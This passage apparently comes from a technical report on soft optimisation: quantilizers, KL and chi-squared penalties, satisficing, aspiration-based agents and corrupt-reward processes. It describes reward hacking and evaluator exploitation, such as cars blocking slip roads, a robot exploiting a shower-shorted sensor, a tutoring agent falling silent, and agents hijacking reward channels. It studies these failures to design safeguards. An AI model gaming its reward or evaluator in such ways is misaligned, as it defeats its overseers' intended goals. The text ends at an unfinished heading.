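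Best-of-n sampling can make a rare answer up to n times as likely, so accuracy on ordinary text is not enough. Suppose designers want to use best-of-1,000 and keep the chance of a disastrous answer below 1 per cent. The cap ensures this only if the model produces such answers less than once in 100,000 times. To be 95 per cent sure of that, they would have to check about 300,000 answers and find no disasters.

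Long answers are harder still, because errors in the probabilities of successive words multiply. If the model makes every word of a 1,000-word plan 1 per cent too likely, it makes the plan about 21,000 times too likely. Errors in opposite directions often cancel, but the designers cannot count on this for the few plans that matter most.

Many of the language models people use have already been optimised against a score through reinforcement learning. If this training has made some way of exploiting the evaluator 1,000 times as common as it is among human demonstrators, best-of-100 can make it 100,000 times as common. Penalties during training can limit the increase that comes from reinforcement learning. Designers could also draw candidates from the model before reinforcement learning, but good answers to hard problems would then be rarer. Finding them would take a larger n, which would allow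 best-of-n to make exploits more common.

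## Distance penalties and target scores

A quantilizer caps how much more likely each action can become relative to the base distribution γ. Engineers more often penalize an average, the KL divergence between the agent's policy and a reference policy, which serves as γ. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most systems that learn from human feedback use such a penalty as of 2026.

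For a single choice, the agent picks its probabilities P(a) to maximise

(expected score under P) − β × (KL divergence of P from γ)

The number β is the price of distance, in points of score per nat, the unit of KL divergence. To find the best P, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which keeps the total probability at 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(a) to zero:

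S(a) − β × (log(P(a)/γ(a)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for P(a) gives

P(a) = γ(a) × exp(S(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(S(a)/β) under γ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with γ as the prior and the score as the evidence. If two actions are equally likely under γ, the odds between them depend only on the difference in their scores, as *GARDO* (2025) points out. With β = 10, a plan that scores 10 points more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other.

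On a thousand equally likely plans with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a KL-penalised agent with β = 10 averages a score of 90 and makes no plan more than ten times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same largest ratio and averages 95. If a fault raises one plan's score from 50 to 200, the quantilizer picks that plan 1 per cent of the time, while the KL-penalised agent picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. The penalty for always taking a single plan is only β × log(1,000), or 69 points, so a large enough error outweighs it.

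If the scores are known to differ by at most w, there is again a limit on how much the probability of an action can grow, which is a factor of exp(w/β). To guarantee a limit of ten for any set of scores between 0 and 100, β must be at least about 43. The average score of a plan chosen from the thousand is then only 68.

### What an average can hide

Suppose an agent raises the probability of an event from one in a million to 1 per cent and leaves everything else in proportion. Its KL divergence from γ is

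0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This divergence is less than half that of best-of-2 sampling, which can at most double an action's probability, yet the event has become 10,000 times as likely. If the event is the market crash that costs $10 billion, the expected hidden cost of a trade has risen from $10,000 to $100 million.

KL divergence is small because it averages the natural logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2. Chi-squared (χ²) divergence averages the ratio itself over the agent's choices and subtracts 1, which gives about 100 for the same change.

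The difference grows as events become rarer. Each limit below is just loose enough to let a one-in-a-million event reach 1 per cent:

| Limit | One in a million can become | One in a billion can become | One in a trillion can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.082 | 1% | 0.57% | 0.39% |
| χ² divergence of 100 | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Largest ratio of 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

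Under the KL limit, the worst-case risk of an event depends only weakly on how rare the event is under the reference policy. Making the event a thousand times rarer under that policy removes less than half of the worst-case risk.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that contains all three. The Rényi divergence of order α is

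D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × log(average of (P(a)/γ(a))^α under γ)

It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. If the agent must keep D_α below a fixed limit, its best policy generally has the form

P(a) proportional to γ(a) × max(0, S(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

for some cut-off t. With α = 2, the ratio of P to γ rises linearly above the cut-off, as in the rule that Huang and colleagues used to correct best-of-n. As α grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero, so all the actions above the cut-off get nearly the same ratio, and the agent becomes a quantilizer.

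### Heavy-tailed errors

How much an agent can exploit the gap between average and largest ratio depends on how extreme the scores get. Suppose the chance that a draw from γ scores above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, so that the average score is 1.5. An agent raises the total probability of scores above some threshold t to 10/t and otherwise behaves like γ. Scores above t average 1.5t, so they add about 15 points to the agent's average wherever the threshold is:

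| Threshold t | Chance of a higher score under γ | Chance under the agent | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores (one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential), a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. For these distributions, Z in the formula for the penalised policy is infinite, so no best policy exists.

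If the extreme scores come from errors and true value has a light tail, the agent ends up with a huge average score and a true value no higher than γ's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They point out that other kinds of policy also score highly, and that which policy an agent learns depends on its training.

With a light-tailed score, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β raises expected true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of real reward models' scores. They ran an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion, on 30,000 random strings of tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, except for Starling's scores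 on random strings, which were ambiguous.

Because sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, they also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and an average score only 0.026 higher. A quantilizer with q = 1/630,000 has the same divergence and would gain far more. The search found nothing like the enormous scores at low KL divergence that the theorem requires, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

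Light tails cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Gao and colleagues found that true value falls under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value. In their example, true value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and only mediocre actions, those with values between −1 and 1, have noisy scores. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value. But a very high score now almost always belongs to a mediocre action with lucky noise, so selecting for ever higher scores never gets the average true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, since a lucky action needs less luck if its value is at the top of the mediocre range.)

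In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the error's tail decides whether over-optimisation does harm, but they assumed that error and goal are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops this assumption, and the rule no longer holds. In one of its examples, the largest errors fall mainly on the least valuable actions, and a lighter error tail makes expected true value fall faster as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts expected true value to about a hundredth with one tail and to about a thousandth with a lighter one.

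Zhang and colleagues tested higher-order penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave its reward model a heavier tail by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their signs, which does not change the ranking. A larger reward model supplied the true values. True value rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under penalties of every order from 2 to 10. They saw the same pattern when the agent searched for nonsense text that exploited a reward model. However, they used β = 1 throughout, and a higher-order divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come simply from a stronger penalty.

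### Chi-squared penalties and correlated scores

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from an assumption that designers can at least partly test, that score and true value have a correlation of r under the reference policy. Let σ_S and σ_V be their standard deviations there. For any policy that does only things the reference policy might do,

(gain in true value)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in score)/σ_S − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

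This follows from splitting the score, in units of its standard deviation, into r times the true value and √(1 − r²) times an error W. Under the reference policy, W is uncorrelated with true value and has mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy can raise the mean of W by at most √χ², and the rest of the gain in score must come from true value.

The bound applies to quantilizers too, since a quantilizer's χ² divergence is 1/q − 1. For evenly spread scores and r = 0.9, the gains in standard deviations are:

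| q | Gain in score | χ² divergence | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 1.21 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 9 | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 1.65 | 19 | −0.28 |

Taylor's guarantee fails when hidden benefits can be large, whereas this one allows hidden effects in both directions. But it requires the correlation, which is hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose a trader's profits have a standard deviation of $10,000, and one trade in a million causes the $10 billion crash. The crash raises the standard deviation of true value to about $10 million, so the correlation between profit and true value is about 0.001. Someone who checked a thousand trades would almost certainly see no crash and estimate the correlation as 1. With the true correlation, the bound guarantees no gain for any quantilizer in the table.

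A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² value of 9. An agent limited to that same value may cause a crash in 0.3 per cent of trades, at an expected cost of $30 million, while the quantilizer's expected cost is at most $100,000.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five tasks. One was a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy score. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the slip roads, which let the motorway traffic flow freely and left the other drivers waiting indefinitely. For each kind of penalty, the table gives the median true value over five training runs at the best strength tested (higher is better):

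| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −12.3 | −11.7 | −11.2 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
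| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | same as for actions | same as for actions |

The last two columns compare how often the policies reach each combination of state and action. In the insulin task, making this comparison mattered much more than the choice between KL and χ². A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions alone stays small even then, and Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty of that kind can guarantee a gain in true value.

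The advantage of χ² over KL was mostly small, and KL did slightly better in the pandemic task when the penalty covered only states. The comparison also uses true value to pick the best strength for each penalty, which designers often cannot do.

Engineers can also leave out the distance penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients during training instead, and finds that this beats a KL penalty, most clearly with weak reward models. The result does not bound hidden cost.

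### References that are themselves learned

In practice, the reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) argues that a KL penalty towards such a model may give little protection, even if the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy.

KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is measured. Suppose a careful person never sends threatening emails, but an imitator gives this a probability of 1 per cent. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual standard of training. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person. An imitator trained to predict what people do can still give some probability to things they never do.

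Cohen and colleagues use an idealised imitator to show how an agent can exploit this. The imitator considers every program that could explain human behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that fits the data so far, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and from then on pursues the highest possible score. Both fit the data equally well, so the second is less probable only because it is longer.

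If the addition takes 30 bits, the imitator assigns the second kind of behaviour a probability of at least about one in a billion. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then maximise its score for the rest of its existence, with a total KL divergence of at most 21 nats. More training data hardly helps. It will include some of the simple events that had not yet happened, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the remaining ones become more complex extremely slowly.

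A quantilizer that chooses whole policies limits the risk of a switch to maximising more tightly than a KL limit does. If the switch has a probability of one in a billion under the imitator, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes it at most once in ten million runs. A KL limit of 4.6 nats, equal to that quantilizer's KL divergence from the imitator, would allow the switch in about a quarter of runs. But one in a billion is only a lower bound on the imitator's probability, and the quantilizer's risk rises in proportion to that probability.

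In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the language model Mixtral played a student in a conversation and the agent played the teacher. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's reference policy was also Mixtral, and the researchers limited the total KL divergence from it over each conversation to 10 or 20 nats.

The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also fell silent, each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation was a series of blank lines, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more of them. A limit of 10 nats allows an agent to behave in a way that the reference policy would behave in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep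 silent after a student said "I didn't want to bother you."

GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral's transcript over the 10-nat agent's in 85 per cent of comparisons, and over the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same limit, so a low average divergence per word did not prevent it. The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent adopted a simple behaviour, silence, that the imitator could not rule out, but it did not do so by waiting for a new event and then searching for the best policy.

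Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example, suppose three models give three actions these probabilities:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
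| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 80 per cent, and it asks a person for help the other 20 per cent of the time. As long as the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit or a quantilizer's cap is therefore at least as strict when set relative to the imitator as when set relative to the person. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute one for a large model.

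### Good enough and capped scores

A designer can also limit what the agent tries to achieve, as in satisficing, which *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) credits to Herbert Simon. How safe this is depends on how the agent finds a good enough action.

An agent that draws actions from γ until one scores at least t is a quantilizer whose q is the share of γ that scores at least t. With a threshold of 95 on the thousand plans, q is about 0.05. If the threshold is 150 and the only plan that passes is a faulty one with a score of 200, the agent always chooses it. An agent that generates plans in some other order, such as the most powerful first, has no limit at any threshold on how much more likely it can make a plan than it is under γ.

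A high threshold can also remove the benefit of selection. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does, the average true value eventually falls back to γ's as the threshold rises. The same applies to a quantilizer as q shrinks.

Capped utility replaces S(a) with the smaller of S(a) and some maximum, so an error can add only a limited amount to the score. Combined with a KL penalty, the cap limits the largest ratio, as described above. With the cap alone, the agent is still a maximiser. If an ordinary plan has a 99 per cent chance of reaching the maximum and seizing a factory raises the chance to 99.9 per cent, the agent will seize the factory.

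The cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap both, the agent has no reason to prefer a loss at the cap to a ruinous one.

Capping the average score is worse than capping each individual score when scores are heavy-tailed. Once a higher average brings little further reward, the agent can still gain by reducing its KL divergence. It does this by getting the same average from rarer and more extreme scores, as the table of thresholds above shows.

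### Aiming for an expected total

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed an agent that tries to bring its expected total score to a target, or into a target range, and has no preference for more. Jobst Heitzig, one of the group, works on such aspiration-based designs. The agent needs a model of its environment with a finite number of states, and it must never return to a state it has left. With one score and a single target value, it works as follows:

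1. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still get from each state and after each action.
2. In its current state, it picks a candidate action by any method.
3. If the target lies within the candidate's range, it takes that action. If not, it aims for the nearest end of the range and mixes the candidate with an action on the other side of the target, so that the average is right.
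4. When it sees the next state, it sets a new target at the same relative position in that state's range, and repeats the process.

Suppose the target is 60 and the candidate action can lead to expected totals of 20 to 50. The agent finds another action with a range of 70 to 100 and tosses a fair coin to choose between them. It aims for 50 if it takes the first action and 70 if it takes the second, so the average is 60.

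Suppose the candidate's range is 40 to 80, and it leads with equal probability to a lucky state, with a range of 60 to 100, or an unlucky one, with a range of 20 to 60. The target of 60 is halfway up the candidate's range, so the agent aims for the midpoint of the new range, which is 80 after good luck and 40 after bad luck. These again average 60. Since every step preserves the average, the expected total over the whole task is exactly 60. The agent accepts 40 after bad luck, whereas an agent that insisted on a total of at least 60 every time would have to aim for the top of its range.

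The method extends to several measures. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for no more than €1 each on average. With two measures, the method finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle around an acceptable point, and uses the triangle instead of the range. With d measures, it needs d + 1 such policies. The preparation time grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions between states.

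An agent whose target range includes the highest possible total starts as a satisficer. However, the range may shift and shrink from step to step, so later targets can exclude the maximum.

Meeting a target does not by itself limit hidden cost, because many policies meet it. Suppose the target is an average of 60 on the thousand plans, and the top-scoring plan has a hidden cost of 500. The base distribution's expected cost is 0.5. These three agents all average 60:

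| Agent | Largest ratio to γ | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top plan 60% of the time and the bottom plan 40% | 600 | 300 |
| Always takes the plan that scores 60 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

The second agent is lucky that the hidden cost doesn't belong to the plan that scores 60. If it did, the agent would incur a cost of 500 every time. By the optimality proof for quantilizers, no rule that averages 60 has a lower maximum ratio than the third agent's.

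Dima and colleagues use the freedom in step 2 to make the agent safer. The agent can favour actions that keep the total predictable, stay close to a default policy, or avoid states from which it could throw the environment into disorder. They advise against fully optimising these criteria, and suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions may be a safeguard, since a random action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This works only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. The criteria are heuristics, and the guarantee applies only to the expected total.

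All these methods give up some performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the cost to be too high for satisficers and quantilizers, because they restrict an agent's planning uniformly, including where the score is right. Their protections differ as follows:

| Method | What it limits | What it assumes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How much likelier each action becomes | Hidden costs are low on average under γ and never negative | 1/q times γ's expected hidden cost |
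| KL penalty | The average logarithm of the ratio | Errors are light-tailed and independent of true value | A rare disaster becomes thousands of times likelier |
| χ² penalty | The average ratio | Score and true value have a known correlation under γ | Rare disasters make the real correlation far lower than it looks |
| Satisficing | How low the score may be | Most adequate actions are safe | Only harmful actions reach the threshold |
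| Capped score | The gain from a very high score | A safe action is as sure to reach the cap as any other | The agent does harm to make reaching the cap more certain |
| Aspiration-based agent | The expected total | The agent's model of the world is accurate | The agent meets its target by doing harm every time |

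## What corrupted reports do to a quantilizer

The probability cap limits how often a quantilizer acts on a corrupted report. If the actions with corrupted reports have a total probability of ε under γ, it picks one of them with probability at most

min(1, ε/q)

The limit holds even if nobody knows which reports are wrong or by how much. With ε = 0.005 and q = 0.1, at most 5 per cent of the agent's choices have corrupted reports.

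Suppose that five of the thousand equally likely plans are worthless, but the evaluator gives each of them the highest possible report, 1. The other 995 have correct reports, and their true values spread evenly from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Chance of a corrupted plan | Average true value | Average true value with honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
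| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.005 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-10 | 5% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Best-of-100 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.99 |

Best-of-n picks a corrupted plan whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Best-of-100 does better here than the quantilizer with the same cap because it draws no corrupted plan 61 per cent of the time.

In this example, a quantilizer loses about q/2 by not always taking the best plan, and about ε/q by sometimes taking a worthless one. The total loss is smallest when q = √(2ε), which is 0.1 here. If four times as many plans had corrupted reports, the best q would double.

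The evaluator cannot tell from the reports that the agent has optimised too far. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1) against the base distribution when the reports decide the winner. Best-of-100 therefore wins about 99 per cent of these comparisons, although 39 per cent of its choices in the example are worthless.

Only errors that move a plan across the cut-off matter. With q = 0.1, raising a plan's report from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't change what the agent does if both values are on the same side of the cut-off. Because ε is a share of probability, an attacker who can corrupt only five actions will do the most damage by choosing common ones. If people take each of those five actions 2 per cent of the time, ε is 10 per cent, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may never choose anything else.

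The same limit covers rules that favour high reports more gradually. In Gillen's *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a rule multiplies each action's base probability by a factor L(a) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The rule's effective q is the average of L(a) under γ divided by the largest L(a). If an agent uses the report itself as L(a), and reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the effective q is 0.5. If five plans in a thousand are corrupted, they make up at most 1 per cent of the agent's choices.

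### The loss in true value

A comparison with honest reports shows how much damage the corruption does. Let P be the quantilizer that uses the actual reports, and P* the quantilizer with the same γ and q that uses the true values. Assume that reports and true values both lie between 0 and 1.

No rule under the same cap has a higher average report than P, so P*'s average report is no higher than P's. It follows that

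(average V under P*) − (average V under P) ≤ (average of V − R under P*) + (average of R − V under P)

The first term on the right is the amount by which the reports understate the value of P*'s choices, and the second is the amount by which they overstate the value of P's. Reliable reports add nothing to either term, and a corrupted report is wrong by at most 1. Each agent picks actions with corrupted reports with probability at most ε/q, so the loss is at most 2ε/q. If the evaluator only inflates reports, V − R is never positive, and the bound falls to ε/q.

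The loss is at most ε/q in every case. Only understated actions can add to the first term and only overstated actions to the second, and no action is both. If the understated actions have total probability ε₁ under γ and the overstated ones ε₂, the loss is at most ε₁/q + ε₂/q = ε/q. In the example with q = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 and the actual loss is about 0.045.

Taylor's guarantee also applies. If a share ε of reports is wrong by at most 1 each, the average error under γ is at most ε, so the agent's average true value is at least its average report minus ε/q. With q = 0.1, the average report in the example is 0.955, which guarantees an average true value of at least 0.905. The agent can calculate this bound without knowing which reports are corrupt, but someone has to supply a trustworthy upper limit on ε.

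These limits are small because they assume that nearly all reports are exactly right. If the designers know only the average squared error under γ, the agent may lose more. Huang and colleagues proved that every selection method can then fall short of some better strategy by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error)

where C, which must be at least 16, limits the average ratio between that strategy's probabilities and γ's. For C = 100 and an average squared error of 0.0001, the shortfall is 0.025. If the same squared error came from one report in 10,000 being completely wrong, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would lose at most 0.01. It could also come from errors of 0.1 throughout the best 1 per cent of actions. Errors of that kind can do more harm than a few enormous ones, because the agent cannot avoid them by spreading its choices.

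### If an adversary writes every report

When ε is 1, an adversary writes all the reports. The hidden-cost bound still holds because its proof used only the probability cap, which a quantilizer satisfies whatever the reports are. The limit on market crashes in the earlier trading example is therefore unchanged.

The agent may become useless, however. The adversary can turn the ranking upside down, so that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws only from the worst tenth of plans. With true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, its average falls to 0.05, while an imitator still gets 0.5. The result is better if ordinary behaviour is already good. Treating 1 − V(a) as the hidden cost gives

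average V under the quantilizer ≥ 1 − (1 − average V under γ)/q

If people average 0.98, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets at least 0.8 even from a wholly dishonest evaluator.

This holds only if the adversary cannot influence γ or q. An adversary who supplies the demonstrations as well as the reports can make a harmful action common in γ before the agent starts to select. If the designers set q by testing the reports, the adversary may also influence q by reporting accurately during the tests and lying afterwards. An agent that quantilizes each step separately gives the adversary a new opportunity to mislead it at every step.

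### Corrupt-reward decision processes

Everitt and colleagues studied corrupted reports in a setting where an agent moves between states and collects reward as it goes. Their corrupt-reward decision process is a Markov decision process with one addition. Each state s has a true value V(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns this into the report the agent sees:

R(s) = C(s, V(s))

In most rooms, the household robot's report equals the true value. In the shower, which short-circuits its sensor, the corruption function C turns every true value into 1. C is fixed, so the robot can enter a corrupt state but cannot make other states corrupt.

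The measure of performance is regret, which is how much less true value an agent gets than one that knew the environment, including its corruption, from the start. An agent's worst-case regret is its largest regret across the class of environments it may face.

Without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well on worst-case regret. Everitt and colleagues proved in their "no free lunch" theorem that if every assignment of true values and every corruption function is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

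The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state worth V(s) is worth 1 − V(s). The corruption function also changes to keep every report the same. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it behaves the same way. If it collects a total true value of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals any agent could collect in the original. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so at least one is half of M − m or more. Since M − m is the largest regret any agent could have in the original, applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

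For example, suppose that totals over ten steps can range from 1 to 9. An agent that collects 8 has a regret of 1. In the mirror image, it collects 2 when it could have collected 9, so its regret is 7.

The household robot faces the same difficulty. It may suspect that the high report in the shower is false and bake cakes instead. But the reports about cakes could be the false ones, and the robot can't tell which are false from anything it observes.

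### Why better reasoning is not enough

Everitt and colleagues therefore added the assumptions that at most m states are corrupt and that the designers may know that certain states, such as those in the laboratory, are safe. They did not assume that reports are always close to the truth, because the boat race and the shower are both counterexamples.

They also made the environment easy. The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay in any state. High true values are common: for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states outside the safe set are worth less than δ. So at least half of these states are worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

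Even so, Everitt and colleagues proved that two kinds of Bayesian agent can have nearly the largest possible regret when only two states are corrupt. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each possible environment and updates these probabilities as it sees reports. One kind maximises its expected reports and will stand in the shower. The other maximises expected true value and uses reports only as evidence, so it gains nothing from false reports.

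Suppose there are ten states with reports of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent learns about each state only by visiting it. Once it has visited them all, it has no more evidence to collect, so it stays in the state that looks best given its initial beliefs. If this is the state with a report of 1, the reports are consistent with an environment where that state is really worth 0.1 and the state with a report of 0.1 is worth 1. In that environment, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. An agent that distrusts perfect reports might prefer the state with a report of 0.9, but in another possible environment that report is the false one. With n such states, the regret per step is 1 − 1/n.

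This is a worst case, and a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs about how its sensors fail might rarely encounter it. Such an agent gets the best average result available according to its beliefs. The theorem matters if the designers cannot be sure those beliefs are accurate, since an agent that settles on a single state may stay in a corrupt one permanently.

### A bound for the quantilising agent

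Everitt and colleagues' quantilising agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then randomly picks a state whose report is at least δ, goes there and stays.

To bound its regret, suppose that there are no safe states and |S| states in all. Let N be the number of states with reports of at least δ. In the worst case, all m corrupt states are among them and are worth nothing. The others are worth at least δ, so the expected true value per step is at least δ × (1 − m/N). Because high values are common, N is at least (1 − δ)|S|, and therefore

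expected true value per step ≥ δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)|S|))

The published proof does not address the possibility that corruption lowers the reports of good states, which would make N smaller. But each corruption used this way leaves one fewer to bring in a bad state, and the inequality still holds as long as m is less than (1 − δ)|S|.

To find the best threshold, write x for 1 − δ and e for m/|S|. The right-hand side becomes

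(1 − x)(1 − e/x) = 1 + e − x − e/x

which is largest when x = √e, where it equals (1 − √e)². No agent can get more than 1 per step, so

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(m/|S|))²

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold, δ | Limit on regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The Bayesian agents could have a regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. Everitt and colleagues compare randomising the agent's choice to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, a method that is usually fast but very slow on certain lists. Shuffling makes a slow run unlikely, even if somebody chose the list to cause one. Similarly, an agent that chooses at random among many states reported as good is unlikely to pick one of a few corrupt ones.

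This agent fixes a score threshold, whereas Taylor's quantilizer fixes a fraction q. The agent's effective q is the share of states that pass the threshold. The assumption that high values are common keeps that share large. Without this assumption, a corrupt state could be the only one to pass, and the agent would always go there.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent randomises over states or actions. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a good state with an honest report, and all the others lead to a worthless state with a slightly higher report. Many learning agents add randomness to their choice of action, for instance by occasionally taking one at random, but this hardly helps if 99 of 100 actions lead to the worthless state. The quantilising agent randomises over the two states, so it gets the good one half the time. The corrupt share used in the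 ε/q limit is 50 per cent if γ gives the states equal probability, but 99 per cent if it gives the actions equal probability.

### Many strategies, one corrupt state

In most environments an agent cannot earn much by staying in one place, which is a reason to pick at random among high-scoring policies instead of high-scoring states. This can fail badly if a single corrupt state gives a very high report and has many routes into and out of it. Of 1,000 high-scoring policies, 990 might get most of their reported reward from that state. A random choice among them would then have a 99 per cent chance of picking a policy that relies on the corrupt state, even if all other states' reports were accurate.

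Everitt and colleagues repair this by looking at where each policy gets its reward. A state's contribution to a policy is the long-run share of time the policy spends there multiplied by the state's report. A set of k states "supports" a policy at level δ if each state in it contributes at least δ/k, so the set contributes at least δ in total. For example, if a policy loops through four states and two of them have reports of 1, those two contribute 0.25 each and together support the policy at δ = 0.5.

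The general quantilising agent chooses non-overlapping sets of states, each supporting some policy at level δ, that together cover as many states as possible. It then picks one of the covered states at random and follows the policy that the state's set supports. The 990 policies that depend on one corrupt state can no longer dominate the random choice, because that state can belong to only one set.

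If the sets cover N states in total, the regret per step is at most

1 − δ × (1 − m/N)

Suppose three sets contain six states, three states and one state, and one of these ten states is corrupt. If the corrupt state is alone in its set, the agent picks the policy for that set with probability 0.1 and may get nothing from it. If the corrupt state is in the set of six, the agent picks the policy for that set with probability 0.6 but loses at most a sixth of the guaranteed δ. The expected loss is at most 0.1δ in both cases.

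The guarantee is weak in environments where the agent spends most of its time travelling. If it can spend only a fifth of its time in rewarding states, δ cannot exceed 0.2, and the limit on regret is at least 0.8.

Everitt and colleagues thought a quantilising agent might do well in the boat race. Circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning, so the agent could accept a score about 20 per cent lower and choose from many winning strategies. An agent that can hijack its reward channel might have to accept a much larger drop in score, because the hijacked reports could be far higher than any uncorrupted ones. But hijacking may take a long and deliberate sequence of actions, in which case few strategies would achieve it.

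### A test on a small grid

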